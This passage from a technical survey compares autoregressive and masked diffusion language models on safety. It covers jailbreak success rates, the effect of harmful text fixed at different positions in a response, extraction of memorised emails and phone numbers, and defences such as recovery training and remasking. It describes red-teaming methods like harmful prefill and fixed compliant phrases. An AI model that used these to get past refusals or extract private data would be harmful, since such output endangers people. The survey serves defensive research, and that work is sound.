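The table covers models that a company runs on its own servers, except in the last row.

| Exposure | Limit on the control | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
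|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature weakens refusals | Cap or fix the temperature | Refusal-gated decoding | Requests the model already answers under greedy decoding |
| Harmful prefill | Do not accept prefill | Recovery training and a streaming classifier | Bad starts from sampling or jailbreaks |
| Token biases suppress refusals | Restrict or remove biases | Streaming classifier | Harm the classifier does not recognise |
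| Token probabilities guide attacks | Return few or none | Monitoring for repeated probing | Estimates from many samples |
| Forced format blocks a refusal | Include a refusal option | Streaming classifier | Harmful text in permitted fields |
| Jailbreak prompt | None | SafeInfer or a streaming classifier | New attacks and mistaken refusals |
| Repeated attempts | Limit attempts per user | Account restrictions | Many accounts or shared jailbreaks |
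| Memorised text | No setting is safest for all text | Output matching against training text | Near copies |
| User runs open weights | None | Safety training before release | Fine-tuning that undoes it |

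## Comparing models that do not generate from left to right

The models discussed so far combine likelihood training with left-to-right generation, so a failure could come from either. Diffusion language models help separate the two. They also learn by giving high probability to training text, but they can fill in the tokens of a response in almost any order. A failure that appears in both kinds of model probably does not depend on left-to-right generation.

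### How a masked diffusion model learns and writes

The most common kind, a masked diffusion model, learns to restore hidden tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe an early large example, LLaDA, in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. It has 8 billion parameters. For each training text, the program picks a random number t between 0 and 1, then hides each token with probability t. The model sees the remaining tokens on both sides of every gap and predicts the hidden ones. The loss is

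L = −average of (1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions and the average over texts and random masks. For a single text of two tokens, a and b, this works out as

L = −½ log[p(a) × p(b | a)] − ½ log[p(b) × p(a | b)]

Each bracket is the probability of the text under one of the two possible orders of filling it in. A model that chose the order at random would produce the text with the average of these probabilities. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and its negative logarithm is 1.20, while L is 1.50. L is never below the true negative log-likelihood, so reducing L in training raises a lower bound on the likelihood.

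L also grows without limit as the probability of a training text under either order approaches zero. Training therefore pushes a masked diffusion model, like an autoregressive one, to keep some probability on abusive or dangerous training text.

To write a response, the program starts with a sequence of mask tokens. At each step, the model predicts every masked token, and the program keeps some predictions and masks the rest again. LLaDA can keep the predictions to which it assigns the highest probability, and can also divide a response into blocks and complete them from left to right.

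In standard masked diffusion, a token never changes once the program has kept it. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that autoregressive models have the same limitation. Some newer models can revise tokens they have already kept. The model that Bie, Cao and colleagues introduced in *LLaDA2.1* (2026) replaces a token when its confidence in a different one passes a threshold. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) instead proposes masking the doubtful token again so that the model can make a new prediction.

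### Decoding choices beyond temperature and truncation

| Choice | Autoregressive model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Which token to write | Greedy, or sampling with temperature and truncation | Greedy, or sampling with a temperature |
| Which position to fill | Always the next one | The most confident, a random one, or a fixed order |
| How many tokens per step | One | From one to the whole response |
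| Whether a token can change | No | Only with editing or remasking |

Filling several positions in one step can produce combinations that would otherwise be unlikely. Suppose "Los Angeles" and "San Diego" each have a probability of 50%. If the program samples both words in the same step, neither choice can depend on the other, and half of the results are "Los Diego" or "San Angeles". Sampling the words in two steps prevents this because the second choice can depend on the first.

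The choice of position may also affect refusals. In *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025), keeping the most confident tokens increased LLaDA's attack success rate on jailbreak prompts by about 10% compared with keeping tokens at random. The paper's explanation is that a confident compliant token at one position can displace a slightly less confident refusal at another. Random choice also made the text less fluent, as a high temperature does, but unlike a high temperature, it made the model safer.

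Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found no such pattern in *A2D*, which compared five filling orders under three kinds of attack. Each attack's success rate against LLaDA varied by only about 6 to 8 percentage points across the orders, and no order was consistently safest. Another model, Dream, looked almost perfectly safe against two of the attacks when it wrote from right to left, but only because it mostly produced end-of-text tokens.

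### Memorisation with any part of the text hidden

The usual extraction test gives a model the start of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the (n, p) measure to any set of hidden positions. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given the visible tokens, has a probability of at least p of restoring all the hidden tokens exactly in at least one of n tries.

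For one filling order, the chance that a single try succeeds is the product of the correct tokens' probabilities, each given the text visible at the start of its step. The order can vary between tries, so the researchers average this product over many orders. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, estimates from 1,024 masks per passage closely matched the success rates in 100,000 generations.

They also prove that using more steps cannot reduce the chance of exact recovery if the extra steps only subdivide the existing ones and the order stays the same. The proof assumes that seeing more of the correct text never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover. In the city example, the chance of recovering "Los Angeles" is 25% in one step and 50% in two. In tests on 200 masks that the model could already fill correctly fairly often, success also rose with the number of steps. Using fewer steps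 therefore reduces exact copying but can also make the text less coherent.

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model of the same size on the same data with the same amount of computation. They then fine-tuned both, along with LLaDA, on the Enron emails. They tested each model on 3,000 texts containing email addresses and 3,000 containing phone numbers, giving it the 100 tokens before the address or number. The table shows how many addresses and numbers were extractable within 10,000 tries.

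| Model | Steps | Emails, p = 50% | Emails, p = 99% | Phones, p = 50% | Phones, p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One per token | 16 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoregressive, 1.1B | One per token | 213 | 139 | 5 | 3 |
| LLaDA, 8B | One | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| LLaDA, 8B | One per token | 179 | 122 | 23 | 17 |

The gap between the two smaller models is large, but generation order may not explain all of it. The diffusion model may have memorised less because it had learned less from the same amount of computation. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that masked diffusion models need 16 times as much computation as left-to-right models to reach the same likelihood. They call likelihood an indirect guide to performance on tasks, but it matters directly for memorisation.

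The test also suits autoregressive training, which always predicts a token from everything before it. Diffusion training masks tokens at random, so it almost never hides exactly an email address while leaving the previous 100 tokens intact. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. A diffusion model can also use text after the gap, so an evaluator should test gaps with text on both sides, where the model may recover more.

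LLaDA's results show that a diffusion model can memorise private details too. It was trained on about 150 times as many tokens as the smaller models, so its similarity to the autoregressive model is weak evidence about the effect of generation order. The check for memorisation is also fairly weak. Enron text received higher probabilities than emails from a different collection, but fine-tuning on Enron would probably also raise the probability of unseen Enron emails. Held-out Enron emails would have been a better comparison.

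### Where refusals form

In autoregressive models, shallow alignment mainly affects the first few tokens in a response, which are also the first ones the model writes. With diffusion models, researchers can separate a token's position from when the program fixes it.

Jeung and colleagues compared two safety-trained versions of LLaDA with the base model as they filled in harmful responses. The KL divergence between each version's predictions and the base model's was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly. This happened whether the models filled positions from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Safety training had again mainly changed the first steps of generation, even when those steps did not fill the start of the text.

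In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of position by fixing the same short phrase, either compliant or refusing, at different places in an otherwise hidden response. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe response. The column headings show how far into the response the phrase began.

| Model and fixed phrase | None | 1% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
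|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA chat, compliant | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream chat, compliant | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

The opening had the largest effect, as in autoregressive models. But a phrase three quarters of the way through could also change the response, particularly in LLaDA, because the model could condition on it while filling in the earlier text.

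Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found instead, in *Where to Start Alignment?*, that fixed text did more damage in the middle of LLaDA's responses than at the start. However, the text they placed at the start expressed general agreement, while the text they placed in the middle continued a set of instructions, so the wording could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used the same wording at every position, so I give their result more weight on the effect of position. Both studies show that safety training on the opening alone leaves the middle exposed.

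### Fixed text in the middle of a response

In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2025), fixing one token from a harmful response at the first of 128 steps raised LLaDA's attack success rate from 2% to 21%. When the intervention came at step 16, with more harmful tokens in place, the rate exceeded 80% in all three models tested.

Yamabe and Sakuma attribute this to safety training that always starts from a fully hidden response, which teaches the model to refuse from that starting point but not to recover from partly harmful text. Their remedy, which resembles recovery training for autoregressive models, is to start training from partly harmful responses and reward the model for reaching a safe one.

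Jeung and colleagues changed the training targets instead. They hid random tokens in harmful responses and trained the model to predict the end-of-text token in every gap. They trained it on the remaining data to restore ordinary text as usual. After this training, the success rate of attacks that fixed harmful text throughout a response fell from 82.9% to 1.3% on LLaDA and from 84.4% to 0% on Dream.

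General ability changed little, and the trained models refused none of the harmless requests in XSTest. LLaDA answered 47.1% of longer harmless requests, down from 55.7% before training, while a later version, LLaDA-1.5, answered 54.3%, up from 45.7%.

The training in this experiment still used cross-entropy, so that kind of loss does not by itself prevent a model from learning to stop harmful text late in generation. Shallow alignment depended instead on which partial responses the training covered and what it taught the model to do with them.

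### Whether revising tokens helps

A model that can revise tokens still has to find the bad ones. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) used LLaDA's internal activations to identify risky tokens. In successful jailbreaks, 80% of these tokens still looked risky 32 steps after the model had fixed them in place, and 72% did after 96 steps.

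Their defence checks the first block of a response. If the block looks harmful, the defence hides it again, along with part of the prompt, and steers the model towards a safer answer. Across three attacks on JailbreakBench requests, this reduced the average attack success rate from 41.4% to 22.7% for LLaDA, but only from 18.5% to 17.3% for Dream. These figures do not measure the benefit of revision alone, because steering also acts on text the model is writing for the first time.

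DiffuGuard also checks and rewrites blocks. Its developers reported that it cut the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, however, it raised Dream's average attack success rate from 18.5% to 42.2%, so a defence of this kind needs testing on each model.

Some evidence suggests that diffusion models recover without such help. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that refusals often later replaced compliant fragments in LLaDA-1.5's early predictions. But Wang and colleagues found that a refusal token had been the top prediction at some early position in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, and that the program kept a refusal token in only 4.1% of them. When the program kept persistent refusal predictions early, LLaDA's attack success rate on HarmBench requests fell from 28.8% to 23.3%, and Dream's from 10.0% to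 5.3%.

Revision can also suffer from exposure bias, which Yao (2026) studied in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*. LLaDA2.1 learns to correct random wrong tokens, but during generation it has to correct its own mistakes, which are usually more plausible. Yao trained a small version of the model further on its own errors. Its accuracy on Chinese school mathematics rose from 82.3% to 87.8%, while the average number of edits per problem fell from 11.9 to 7.5. On a harder mathematics test, it solved 9 of 30 problems, as before.

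The main comparison was with the original model, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the kind of error used. The tests measured accuracy, not refusals, but they suggest that training contexts can differ from a model's own output even when the model does not generate from left to right.

### How much generation order explains

The likelihood objective creates risks whether or not a model generates from left to right, because it rewards the model for assigning probability to unwanted text in the training data and for memorisation. The lower bound on false statements should also apply to both kinds of model, since it does not depend on generation order.

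Early choices also influence the rest of the output in these models, but the generation order changes where in the text those choices can appear. Fixed text at any position can affect the rest, so a harmful prefill at the start is one case of a wider problem. Errors from sampling several tokens at once occur only in parallel generation.

The evidence is much weaker on whether diffusion models are safer overall. LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, while Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A difference in their refusal rates could therefore come from data or post-training rather than from how they generate text. Diffusion models also differ greatly from one another. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, plain harmful requests succeeded 14.6% of the time on LLaDA and 0.2% on Dream.

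Comparisons with these models also don't fully isolate the effect of generation order. Xie and colleagues found that LLaDA tends to fill in its responses almost from left to right, even when it could use another order. Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, so some of Dream's behavior may come from Qwen2.5's training.

Luo and colleagues' matched pair of models is the best control here, but it covers only memorisation. A comparable test of refusals would train two models on the same pretraining data and safety examples until they fit ordinary text equally well, then fix the same harmful tokens in place in their responses. It would also vary the order in which the diffusion model fills in tokens, to separate the effect of order from that of training.
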